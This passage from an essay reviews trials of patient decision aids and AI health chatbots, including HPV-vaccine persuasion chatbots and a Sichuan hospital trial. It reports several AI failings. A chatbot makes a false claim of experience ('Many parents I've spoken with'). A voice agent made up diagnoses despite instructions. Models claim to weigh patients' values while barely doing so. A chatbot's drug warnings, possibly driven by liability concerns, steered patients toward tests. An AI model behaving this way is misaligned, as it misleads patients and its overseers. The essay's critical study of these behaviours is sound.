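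The advantage may shrink when the control group also gets good information. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* (Jansen, Henskens and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 134 women at a Dutch hospital. All of them received leaflets, a website and detailed consultations, and half also received an online aid a week before first seeing the plastic surgeon. The main outcome was decisional conflict, a score from 0 to 100 for how unsure, uninformed and unsupported a person feels about a decision. It averaged 17 with the aid and 20 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who score 25 or less are generally ready to act, so the aid had little left to improve. Jansen and colleagues cite two other trials of breast reconstruction aids, one by Jacqueline ter Stege and colleagues and one by Mary Politi and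 colleagues, that also found no reduction in decisional conflict when the control group received a good leaflet or pamphlet.

### Should an aid ever favour an option?

Volk and colleagues state that aids do not advise people to choose one option over another. NHS England's *Why decision support tools?* adds that aids do not aim to influence decisions. It also says that they can lead to fewer patients wanting surgery, and describes them as a core part of the plan to clear the backlog of treatment left by the pandemic. These claims are consistent, because some patients who learn about alternatives will decide against an operation. But a health service with a long waiting list stands to benefit when fewer patients want surgery, so it has a reason to let outsiders check its aids for balance.

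In *Decision aids* (2013), Blumenthal-Barby, Cantor and colleagues challenged the rule that decision aids should be balanced, arguing that nudging is sometimes more ethical. They identified three situations in which balance should not be the goal, and conceded that their arguments were controversial. Volk, a coauthor, was a leading member of IPDAS, so the disagreement exists within the field.

Their first example is early prostate cancer. Doctors often fail to tell men that active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses, is a reasonable alternative to immediate surgery or radiation. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues suggest designing aids that promote it. This failure is a good reason to tell every man about surveillance, but the balance standard already requires aids to include every reasonable option. An aid that also promotes surveillance may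 mislead a man who would find it unbearable to live for years with an untreated cancer.

The second example, as Medical News Today reported, is colorectal cancer screening. Guidelines recommend it for most people from middle age, so a doctor has good grounds to recommend it too, and can do so openly after the patient has seen the figures. In a similar case, HealthLink BC sensibly tells people with heart disease that doctors recommend statins for them, instead of presenting the choice as balanced, which few doctors think it is.

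In the third example, a patient is choosing between two blood thinners. She would have to inject heparin once or twice a day, while the other drug requires changes in diet and frequent tests. In Baylor College of Medicine's *'Nudge' can be ethical choice*, Blumenthal-Barby says that a decision aid should ask what matters most to the patient and then encourage the option that fits best. This proposal is the most convincing of the three because the patient supplies the goal and can see how the advice follows from it.

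A decision aid that recommends an option relies heavily on its values exercise. A woman using the statin aid might lean against the drug on three of the four scales and still want it because her mother died young of a heart attack. An aid that only counted her answers would wrongly advise against the drug. The aid should therefore show which answers led to its recommendation and let her correct them. It should also keep the recommendation separate from the facts, so that she can read the numbers before anyone interprets them for her.

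### Trials of AI aids

ChatGPT isn't a decision aid just because a person can ask it whether to take a statin. Perhaps nobody has checked which options it will mention, where its numbers come from or whether it will ask about the person's values. Research on AI decision aids covers both general chatbots and tools built for one decision, and the results for one kind don't apply to the other.

In *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026) randomised 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms to use ChatGPT-4o, a general chatbot, before their first visit, after it or not at all. Patients asked whatever they liked about their main concern. Decisional conflict did not differ between the groups, either straight away or after three months, and neither did satisfaction or understanding of the diagnosis. As in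 the Dutch trial, conflict was low in every group. The chatbot's answers averaged an American 11th- to 12th-grade reading level, whereas Jansen's aid used sixth-grade language. A newer model might do better, especially if told to write simply.

In *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues gave patients with hip or knee arthritis a chatbot with information about their diagnosis, tailored to their goals, before they saw a surgeon. In a preliminary analysis of 51 patients, those who used it felt clearer about their values than those who received standard care, scoring 8.3 against 22.6 on the values part of the decisional conflict scale, where lower scores mean greater clarity. They also did better on items about benefits and choice. The evidence is weak, because the researchers tested many items in a small group and the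 significant results only just passed the usual threshold. The control group also received no extra material, so an ordinary leaflet might have helped as much as the chatbot.

HealthExec's *AI decision aid improves patient outcomes* describes a more demanding comparison, in which Prakash Jayakumar and colleagues tested an older kind of AI with 129 patients considering a knee replacement. The control group received education, while the other group also received an assessment of their preferences and personal estimates of how surgery would turn out. The second group scored higher on the trial's measure of decision quality and reported more shared decision-making, higher satisfaction and better function four to six months later. Consultations did not take longer. The AI predicted outcomes from patient data and did not hold a conversation, so the trial supports combining personal estimates with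 an assessment of preferences but provides little evidence about chatbots. It also does not show which of the two additions helped.

*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for arthritis that begins in childhood, built on OpenAI's o3 model. The tool takes a patient's history and preferences and recommends treatments. Recommending treatments goes beyond what a decision aid should do under the IPDAS definition. Three specialists rated the tool's answers for ten cases. For safety and for acknowledging the patient's preferences, 97% of the ratings were acceptable, compared with 70% for appropriate treatment and 60% for factual consistency. In three cases, the specialists criticised the tool for recommending methotrexate to patients who had already taken it and needed something stronger.

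The tool's recommendation matched each specialist's in only 10% of cases, but the specialists matched one another in at most 10%, so their judgement was not a reliable standard for judging the tool. When experts disagree this much, recommending a single treatment hides how open the decision is, and a balanced aid would present several.

The 34 patients in the study valued the preparation more than the advice. The questionnaire made them think about what they wanted, and some expected it to help them speak up with a stern doctor. When asked whether the tool would help them choose a medicine, 52% answered "maybe". One adolescent worried that patients would trust AI too much and come to appointments with a "false sense of superior knowledge".

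### What a model recommends when it doesn't know the patient's values

It is easier to acknowledge a patient's preference than to act on it, and *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) measured both in four AI models. The models were given two cases, one about a patient on chemotherapy and the other about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case came in 13 versions. Twelve included a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, and the thirteenth included a note that the patient had stated no preferences. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

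| Model | Score with no stated values | Average shift with stated values | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

Every response from every model included a claim to have taken the patient's values into account, yet the average shifts were only 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (Basu also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which is inconsistent with his own figures.) Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before it reasoned did not help. Asking it to score each treatment against those values made its shifts slightly more likely to go in the right direction, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

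The first column of scores matters most for neutrality. To recommend a treatment without knowing what the patient wants, a model has to give some weight to longer life, side effects and risk. Its recommendation therefore includes a value judgement the patient never made, much as a preselected answer on an advance directive does. A user may get more aggressive advice from one model than from another without knowing that the difference comes from those weights rather than her illness. GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 for the heart patient and 3.0 for the cancer patient, so a single label would not describe it well.

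The experiment is too small to rank the models. It used two cases, ran each version once and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice, so a score of 3.5 from one model and 2.0 from another could describe much the same treatment. A small shift can also be appropriate, since chest discomfort may need urgent tests regardless of how the patient feels about medication. Clinicians would have to read the recommendations to settle this, and Basu plans a larger study in which they do.

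### Why generated text is hard to certify

A developer who wanted an AI health assistant to meet the standards for decision aids could have it take outcome numbers from a reviewed table, with sources and a date, rather than generate them itself. The assistant would present every reasonable option in equal detail, ask about the user's values before recommending anything, and disclose who profits from each choice. The developer would then test it against a good conventional aid. Both chatbot trials instead compared their chatbot with ordinary care, and they measured decisional conflict, which reflects how patients feel about a decision rather than whether it fits their values.

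Certification is harder to apply to AI, because the IPDAS criteria assume a fixed text. An assessor can read every word of the NICE aid, and every patient then sees the same pages. Right Decisions' *Should I take a statin*, a Scottish health service assessment of an aid with the same title and date, checks it against each criterion. It notes that harms and benefits are displayed similarly, and fails the aid on plain language because its reading age is over 11.

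A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so an assessor can only check a sample. If she reads 300 answers and finds no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 errors in a million conversations. The sample also has to include realistic users, such as those who leave out symptoms or argue back. The result applies only to the version she tested. Jansen's team updates its aid every two years or when guidelines change, and someone can review the new text each time. A company can change a chatbot's model or instructions overnight, and the certificate would then no longer describe what patients see.

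Instructions alone can't guarantee that a model stays within its role. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) built a voice agent that asked older patients in an emergency department five questions about their values, such as what a good day looks like. The team instructed it not to say anything about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Of 55 patients, 49 completed the conversation, and they felt nearly as well heard by the agent as by their doctors. But in one conversation the agent made up diagnostic statements. The team traced its early technical failures to a fault in how the system stored the conversation, and saw no more after fixing it. This suggests the fix worked, but the remaining conversations were too few to rule out rare errors.

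Doctors' explanations vary too, and nobody certifies each sentence, which is one reason to give patients a fixed aid as well as a conversation. An AI assistant could do the same, with reviewed screens that present the options, numbers and values exercise, and a model that only answers questions about them. An assessor could approve the screens like any other aid and test the model separately whenever it changed. This would work for statins or knee replacements, where somebody has already done the research and built an aid. A general chatbot also gets questions about decisions for which no aid exists, and it would have no reviewed screens for those.

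## Chatbots that urge parents to accept the HPV vaccine

A balanced decision aid suits a choice between reasonable options, but health authorities see only one good option when a child is due for the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. HPV is sexually transmitted and causes almost all cervical cancers and some other cancers. The vaccine prevents about 90% of these cancers and works best before a child is exposed to the virus, so parents usually make the decision, and many delay or refuse. Clinicians openly recommend the vaccine, and researchers have tested chatbots meant to get more parents to accept it.

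### Announcing or asking

A clinician can bring up vaccination by presuming that the parent will agree or by asking what the parent wants. Opel, Heritage and Taylor (2013), in *The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions at Health Supervision Visits*, analysed videos of 111 check-ups of children under 20 months old in the Seattle area. When clinicians raised the subject, 74% of them began presumptively, as in "Well, we have to do some shots". The rest used a participatory opening, such as "What do you want to do about shots?" Parents resisted 26% of the presumptive openings and 83% of the participatory ones.

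The opening may not have caused this difference, because clinicians used participatory openings more often with hesitant parents (41%) than with others (11%). The researchers also classed "You're still declining shots?" as participatory, though a clinician would ask that only of a parent who had refused before. After the researchers adjusted for hesitancy and other factors, the odds of resistance were 17.5 times as high with a participatory opening, but the 95% interval ran from 1.2 to 253.5. "Resistance" also included questions that a doctor who wants informed consent should welcome, such as where a baby would catch hepatitis B.

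*Announcements versus conversations to improve HPV vaccination coverage* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2017) gives better evidence, from a randomised trial of 30 clinics in North Carolina. Staff in one group of clinics had an hour's training in announcements, which are brief statements that assume the parent is ready to vaccinate. Staff in a second group learned to hold open-ended conversations, and a third group had no training. Over six months, the share of 11- and 12-year-olds with at least one HPV dose rose by 5.4 percentage points more in the announcement clinics than in the untrained ones (95% interval 1.1 to 9.7). The conversation clinics did no better than the untrained ones. These figures cover 17,173 children and come from the state's vaccination registry, so they measure actual vaccinations rather than what parents said. Neither kind of training made a difference for teenagers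 aged 13 to 17.

In the national survey reported in *Use of presumptive recommendations and other strategies to encourage HPV vaccine uptake*, 58% of American primary care professionals said they usually introduced the HPV vaccine with a presumptive recommendation, or announcement.

### Does an announcement weaken consent?

An announcement works much like a default that the clinician speaks instead of printing on a form. The main worry, described in *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy*, is that clinicians nudge parents without their knowledge, even though parents can still refuse. Leask, Kinnersley and colleagues had already warned health professionals in *Communicating with parents about vaccination* (2012) not to treat a parent's attendance at an appointment as consent. In a later reply to the Seattle study, Leask and others argued that presumptive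 talk encourages acquiescence and could eventually reduce vaccination by damaging trust.

The Seattle visits give this argument some support. In *The Influence of Provider Communication Behaviors on Parental Vaccine Acceptance*, Opel, Mangione-Smith and colleagues (2015) found that parents were much less likely to accept every vaccine after a participatory opening, but much more likely to rate the visit highly. The estimate for ratings is again very imprecise, and nobody followed the families to see whether the less satisfied parents came back.

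Opel and colleagues call the typical conversation "simple consent", in which the clinician explains what she will do and the parent agrees. They think this may be enough for a low-risk vaccine with no accepted alternative, especially when parents also get a written information sheet, but that hesitant parents may need something closer to informed consent. Many visits lacked even a good explanation, since clinicians did not mention side effects in 45% of them and did not invite questions in 62%.

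The wording can also mislead. A clinician who tells a parent "we have to do some shots" is saying something false if the parent may decline them. Another opening that the researchers classed as presumptive is more honest: "So we'll do 3 shots and the drink. Is that okay?" It still assumes agreement, but it gives the parent an easy chance to object. A clinician could improve it by saying that she recommends the vaccines and naming their common side effects. The parent also needs to know that she can refuse without losing her child's doctor, since American paediatricians disagree about whether to dismiss families who refuse vaccines.

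### A chatbot for parents in Chinese schools

Chatbots that promote vaccines have mostly answered questions and offered arguments. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (2025), Hou, Wu and colleagues tested such a chatbot in 2024 with parents of unvaccinated girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, in Shanghai and Anhui Province. They randomly assigned 180 school classes to two groups and analysed results from 2,671 parents. Families in these areas paid for the vaccine themselves. A dose cost about $48 for a Chinese-made version and $183 for an imported one that protects against more strains. Parents preferred the imported version, but it was scarce.

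The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew on a database of material from Chinese health authorities, which public health experts had checked. Parents could consult an "expert", which gave detailed answers with references, or a warmer "nurse". They could use the chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks, and coordinators sent them the link every four days. Accounts of the trial differ on what the control group received. According to Hou and colleagues, these parents received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine and could not use the chatbot until after the trial.

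| Result after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Vaccination booked | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Average score on ten facts and rumours | 7.1 | 6.2 |

In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Most of the difference came from bookings, which parents reported themselves. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records, but there were only 17 in one group and 1 in the other. Bookings are still a reasonable measure because the wait for the imported vaccine could be half a year or longer.

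The chatbot changed what parents did without detectably changing how willing they were to accept the vaccine. Nearly three-quarters were willing at the start, and willingness fell slightly in both groups. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot helped willing parents to act. Parents asked it about prices, eligibility and appointments as well as safety, and its database included information on where to get the vaccine.

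The reminders may also account for part of the effect. Hou and colleagues could confirm that 1,051 parents had a real exchange with the chatbot, and 69 of them (6.6%) had their child vaccinated or booked an appointment. Their published counts imply that 23 of the other 243 parents in the same group (9.5%) did too. Some of those 243 may have used the chatbot under details the researchers could not match, or had another family member use it. But if many of them never opened it, something other than its answers prompted them, perhaps the repeated messages about HPV. A control group that received links to a leaflet every four days would have shown how much the conversation added.

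### Chatbots against a public health text

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, studied a more reluctant audience and used a harder comparison. They recruited parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children, to their knowledge, had not had the HPV vaccine. The parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating within a year at an average of 28 on a scale from 0 to 100.

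At least a week later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to one of four groups. One group read about 600 words of government information on the vaccine. Two others talked to GPT-4o, which wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to three informal sentences at a time for the other. Parents in these three groups had to spend at least three minutes on the text or the chatbot. The last group received no message.

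A JAMA Network journal has published a randomised trial by the same nine researchers, *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. Its title describes the same comparison, so it may well be the same experiment and should not count as independent confirmation. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint, which was released before peer review. Of the 1,305 parents who entered the randomised stage, the preprint analyses only the 930 who finished it and passed the checks. The table shows each group's gain in intention over the parents who received no message.

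| Group | Straight afterwards | In standard deviations | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government text | 12.3 points | 0.52 | 7.4 points |
| Chatbot, usual style | 10.3 points | 0.44 | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, short replies | 7.1 points | 0.30 | No clear effect |

Both chatbots raised parents' intentions to vaccinate at first, but the effect had faded within 15 days, while the text's effect lasted. None of the three detectably changed whether parents later said their child had been vaccinated, or made American parents more likely to click a link to book a vaccination.

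From the start, the chatbot with short replies did worse than the text, perhaps because it gave parents less information. It wrote an average of 377 words per conversation, compared with 873 for the chatbot with the usual style. Parents found the chatbot with the usual style more empathetic than the text, but rated both chatbots' messages as less effective than the text.

### Why the results differ

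Part of the answer is that the chatbots were compared with different alternatives. The Chinese parents in the control group may have seen little about HPV during the two weeks, while Sehgal and colleagues required their comparison group to spend at least three minutes on a good summary. They describe another trial, by Xu and colleagues, in which a chatbot raised vaccination intentions by about 4 points more than an official American brochure did. Parents in that trial talked to the chatbot for 12 minutes on average but had to spend only one minute on the brochure.

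The Chinese parents could also keep using the chatbot for two weeks, but most used it only once or twice, typically for about three minutes at a time. Repeated access therefore explains less than it first seems to, unless the reminders mattered more than the conversations.

Endorsement may have mattered too. In China, class teachers recruited the parents, head teachers signed letters of support, and the chatbot's information came from national health authorities. Parents in the other trial used an unfamiliar chatbot in a paid online survey. Sehgal and colleagues add that trust in AI is more than twice as high in China as in the three countries they studied, and that American officials were spreading unreliable information about vaccines at the time. Neither trial varied who endorsed the chatbot, so the effect of endorsement is unknown.

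The difference in results probably owes more to how willing the parents were at the start and what each trial measured. Most of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, and their trial counted bookings. The Western parents were mostly unwilling, and the main measure was their intention to vaccinate. The trials suggest that a chatbot can help willing parents to act and can briefly raise the intentions of reluctant ones. Neither trial shows that a chatbot can change a reluctant parent's mind for long enough to get a child vaccinated.

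These results are modest compared with those in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. A person can donate during a conversation, whereas a parent has to arrange an appointment and take the child to it. Newer models might also do better than GPT-4o. But for this vaccine, the relevant comparison is with a good leaflet or a family doctor, and neither HPV trial compared a chatbot with a doctor.

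### Persuading a parent on a child's behalf

HPV vaccination meets the condition of clear evidence better than most medical decisions do. Swindell and colleagues would let a doctor steer a patient when one option best serves the patient's goals, and preventing cancer fits almost any parent's goals. Vaccination also protects other people by reducing the spread of the virus, which Oxman and colleagues count as a further reason to persuade.

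Beneficent persuasion is supposed to serve the person persuaded, but here the chatbot persuades the parent, while the child gets the injection and most of the benefit. This strengthens the case for persuasion, because a competent adult may refuse treatment for herself for any reason but is supposed to decide for her daughter in the daughter's interests. Because the daughter is the one being vaccinated, she also has a claim to be heard. Vaccination in China requires the child's agreement as well as the parent's consent, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not communicate with the girls, which may have affected the girls' autonomy. An assistant could encourage parents to discuss the vaccine with their children and offer an explanation written for a 12-year-old.

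Even when vaccination is clearly a good idea, parents may reasonably differ over which vaccine to choose and when. About 44% of the Chinese families earned less than 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) a year, so two doses of the imported vaccine would cost them at least 2.6% of their annual income. Some Chinese cities and provinces had begun vaccinating schoolgirls for free, and a mother who wanted to wait for a free dose might have understood her situation well. An assistant that serves her goals would tell her about the cheaper vaccine and any local plans for a free one, even if she then postponed the appointment.

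### What the parents were told

The Western trial fails the condition of openness. The researchers instructed both chatbots to "very effectively persuade parents" to have their child vaccinated. But the screen that parents saw before the conversation said its purpose was to see how people and AI discuss complicated topics, and told them to remember that "AI is neutral and nonjudgmental". The researchers also gave each chatbot the parent's main worry from the earlier survey, and had it open by presenting this as a concern other parents had expressed. The Chinese parents, by contrast, received letters explaining the study's purpose, and they very likely understood what an HPV vaccine chatbot was about.

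Researchers have a reason to hide a chatbot's aim of persuading parents to vaccinate, since parents who know it may give the answers they think the researchers want. A clinic or health ministry that offers a chatbot to the public doesn't have that justification. Because the researchers hid the aim, the trial can't show how parents would respond to a chatbot that disclosed it. Parents might resist such a chatbot, or trust it more for being open.

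A clinician reviewed the medical content of 50 chatbot responses and found all of them accurate and appropriate. With a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the clinician saw only responses that another model had rated as rich in evidence.

In one of the preprint's two sample conversations, the chatbot also makes a false claim that a medical check would probably miss. It tells a parent that "Many parents I've spoken with" have questions about the vaccine. The chatbot had no such experience, and the claim gives it the authority of a nurse who does.

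The same opening message asks whether the parent has concerns and then, without waiting for an answer, describes the vaccine as safe and effective. The chatbot lists the side effects, such as a sore arm, fever or fainting, only if the parent asks about them. These are minor compared with the risk of cancer, but Kerr and Reed's objection in *Montgomery* to relying on patients' questions still applies. A developer could easily have the chatbot state its aim and the common side effects in its first message.

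Neither trial tested a chatbot that makes announcements. Instead of arguing for the HPV vaccine, a clinic's chatbot could tell a father that his son is due for it and has an appointment on Thursday. The North Carolina trial suggests that this might raise uptake, but its clinicians saw families in person and could respond when a parent looked worried. The message would need to say that the clinic recommends the vaccine, list the side effects and let the father decline as easily as accept.

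## A Chinese hospital trial of chatbot advice before the visit

Researchers told the chatbots in the Western HPV trial to persuade parents, but a chatbot can also influence medical decisions without being told to. The preprint *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot meant only to help patients prepare for a hospital visit. Patients offered the chatbot received fewer prescriptions and more tests.

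The trial ran for a month from 2 June 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan Province. Patients there book directly with specialists, without a family doctor to advise them first, and a visit lasts about nine minutes. The average patient was 45, and farmers made 44% of the visits. Some patients who booked online received a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before the appointment. The chatbot offered to discuss symptoms and medication, and reminded users that it did not replace a doctor's advice.

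### Two rounds of randomisation

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 117 doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. Each online appointment with an exposed doctor then had a 50% chance of giving the patient chatbot access. Patients of unexposed doctors never got access. Patients completed 5,828 visits to exposed doctors with chatbot access, 5,838 visits to exposed doctors without it, and 6,010 visits to unexposed doctors.

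Comparing the first two groups shows the direct effect of access, because the same doctors see both. But the comparison could understate the chatbot's influence if those doctors change how they prescribe. For example, a doctor who met several chatbot users wary of antibiotics might begin prescribing fewer to everyone, which would lower prescribing in both groups. Comparing them with the unexposed doctors would reveal this spillover, because the unexposed doctors' prescribing would stay the same.

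Patients without access to the chatbot received similar care from exposed and unexposed doctors, so there was no sign of a spillover. But only about 9% of the exposed doctors' visits in the trial involved someone who had used it, which gave the doctors little reason to change their habits.

### What the chatbot advised

Two-thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Patients mentioned medication in 11.4% of messages and tests in 8.5%, but the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify whether each reply recommended a test or treatment and whether it cautioned against one.

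| Topic | Replies that mentioned it | Mentions with a caution | Mentions recommending it without caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58.2% | 3.3% | 94.5% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 90.8% | 3.8% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| Other medication | 58.9% | 69.7% | 19.1% |

The chatbot recommended "other medication" in 63% of the replies that mentioned it, usually with a warning. But it almost never warned about tests, although they can cause false alarms and lead to further procedures.

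The classification rules exaggerate the contrast somewhat. They counted any statement that a drug would not work as a caution, including a reply that antibiotics have no effect on a tooth cavity. Advice to have a blood test if a fever lasted more than three days counted as a recommendation without caution, even though it was conditional.

### Being offered the chatbot and using it

The table below shows changes in percentage points, after adjustment for patients' characteristics and for which doctor they saw.

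| Result of the visit | Average | Effect of being offered access | Effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −26.7 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −12.9 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −8.9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16.1 |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7.0 |

Patients with access used the chatbot before 17.1% of visits, which is why the figures in the last column are so much larger. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, the whole 4.6-point fall in prescriptions came from the 17.1% of visits where patients used it, a fall of about 27 points in those visits (4.6 ÷ 0.171). The larger figures therefore apply to people who use a chatbot when a hospital offers one. These users were more often young, male, employed and on a first visit, so the figures are weak evidence of how an older farmer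 would have responded.

The offer may also have affected people who never opened the link, because the hospital sent a separate message encouraging them to use the chatbot before the visit, which may have led some to prepare in other ways. The result for traditional medicine gives a reason to suspect this. The chatbot mentioned traditional medicine in at most 14% of conversations, so those warnings alone could cut prescribing by 13 points only if they prevented a prescription for nearly every patient who read one. Alternatively, the chatbot's warnings about other drugs may have discouraged people from using traditional medicine too, or the true effect may be smaller, since the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 21 points.

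The effects on prescriptions and tests overall are better supported than the others. The result for antibiotics was no longer statistically significant when Chen and colleagues counted only each patient's first visit during the trial, and the result for return visits was only marginal to begin with.

Chatbot access had larger effects when doctors valued what patients had learned elsewhere. After the trial, Chen and colleagues asked doctors how helpful it was when patients had learned about medicine from other sources. Among doctors who answered "very helpful", access reduced prescribing by about 10 points and increased testing by about 9. Among the rest, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing barely changed.

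These changes match the direction of the chatbot's advice, but the trial cannot show that the slant caused them, because the comparison groups received no information in its place. A balanced leaflet might also have reduced prescribing, since doctors in a 2011 Chinese study by Janet Currie and colleagues prescribed fewer antibiotics to simulated patients who seemed to know about the drugs. Adding a group with a more even-handed chatbot would have shown how much the slant mattered.

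### Satisfaction and compliance

Only 13% of patients answered a survey after their visit. Among respondents with chatbot access, 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the other respondents. After adjustment, the gap was 4.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 7.8. Respondents with access were 3.2 points less likely to be very satisfied, but chance could explain that difference. Fewer patients with access answered the survey, so the results may partly reflect who replied.

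The doctors, who did not know about the trial while it was running, had a different impression. Nearly all of them completed a survey. In the exposed group, 24.8% thought their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% in the unexposed group. But the share who considered their patients very compliant was 5.7 points lower in the exposed group. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only 171 doctors.

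Hospital records showed no matching change in behaviour. Patients with and without access to the chatbot bought their prescribed drugs and completed their tests at similar rates, although the records could not show whether they took the drugs at home. Lower compliance is not necessarily harmful. A patient who no longer intends to follow every instruction may have a good question about an antibiotic, or she may stop a drug she needs because of a routine warning. Of the chatbot users who answered the survey, 80.6% said they had told their doctor about it, so the doctor could respond.

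After the trial ended, exposed and unexposed doctors practised similarly. Chen and colleagues also followed the patients from October to December 2025. Those who had been offered access were now as likely as the others to receive a prescription. Their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, but this difference was only marginally significant.

### Liability or medical caution?

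Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to developers' concern about liability. A company might be sued if a drug its chatbot recommended harms a patient, whereas patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. This explanation is an interpretation of the results, not a prediction they confirmed. The trial's public registration, Chen's *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (2025), describes a test of whether language models could improve the quality of care and does not mention a shift from drugs to tests.

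Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for how its models should behave, as evidence of the motive. One stated goal is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, but another is to prevent serious harm to users. Either goal could lead a developer to add warnings about drugs. The preprint also doesn't name the model behind the hospital's chatbot, and the startup that adapted it may have added its own instructions.

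Chen and colleagues also sent the same opening messages from patients to six other models, and the results are stronger evidence that design matters. When they mentioned tests, every model recommended them without caution at least 92% of the time, but the rate for medication ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that the models would not differ so much if they were simply reflecting the medical evidence. They may be right, but the differences don't show that the designers were thinking about lawsuits. GPT-4o recommended medication without caution in more than half of its mentions, while GPT-5.5, from the same company, was closest to the hospital's more cautious chatbot.

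Sound medical caution could also explain much of the slant. A chatbot cannot examine a patient or read her records to check what else she takes or whether she is pregnant, so it makes sense for it to warn her about drugs. A test is a natural suggestion for someone who asks what is wrong. The lack of warnings about tests is harder to justify medically, since a careful doctor would mention false alarms. Models may have learned this pattern from drug leaflets that list side effects and web pages with advice to get checked.

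Other studies don't settle the matter. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 real patient questions. All four advised seeing a doctor more strongly when the symptoms were more urgent, as one would expect from medical caution. But three of them usually told people with low-urgency symptoms to see a professional too, which could be excessive caution or self-protection.

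UNSW (2025) describes an experiment in which the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot advised simulated patients with asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous kind of chest pain. It recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9% of consultations and inappropriate medication in 57.8%. This matches the earlier pattern of readily recommending tests, but not the earlier caution about drugs, which may therefore depend on the model or its role.

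Researchers could separate these explanations by asking models about a low-risk drug and a riskier test, such as paracetamol and a colonoscopy. A medically cautious model should warn more about the colonoscopy, while one designed to avoid blame for drugs might warn more about the paracetamol. Researchers could also compare a model before and after safety training. If the slant was present before, the training data would be a likelier source than the safeguards. To show that liability mattered, they would need a developer's internal instructions, or a change in the law that altered companies' liability while the medical evidence stayed the same.

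### Steering without a persuader

Whatever caused the slant, there is no sign that anyone involved set out to reduce prescriptions or increase testing, which makes the influence hard to classify. A true warning about side effects gives a patient a reason she can weigh, but if she reads warnings about drugs and none about tests, her comparison is lopsided. A doctor who arranged the facts this way to change her choice would be manipulating her, but the chatbot could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

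Rules about intentions can miss this kind of influence. OpenAI recognises "selective emphasis" as a form of steering, but its ban on steering applies only when a model is pursuing an agenda of its own. Its rule against misleading omissions covers only deliberate ones. Swindell and colleagues' rule that doctors should never rebias patients for personal gain also concerns motive. A developer could have good motives and still release a chatbot that sends too many people for tests.

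The developer should therefore check the advice itself. It could count how often warnings accompany each kind of recommendation, as Chen and colleagues did, and ask doctors which warnings were justified and which were missing. If the developer found an unjustified slant and left it in place, it could no longer call the slant unintended. The standard reminder to consult a doctor does not solve the problem, because users can't learn from it that the chatbot warns them far more readily about drugs than about tests.

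### The comparison with defensive medicine

Doctors also put protecting themselves ahead of their patients' interests. *Explainability matters* (2025) defines defensive medicine as departing from usual or good practice solely to reduce the risk of lawsuits and complaints. This practice can lead to unnecessary drugs and procedures. A doctor who orders a scan for this reason presents a self-interested decision as medical advice. If the liability explanation is right, a chatbot's warnings similarly protect its developer while being presented as advice for the user.

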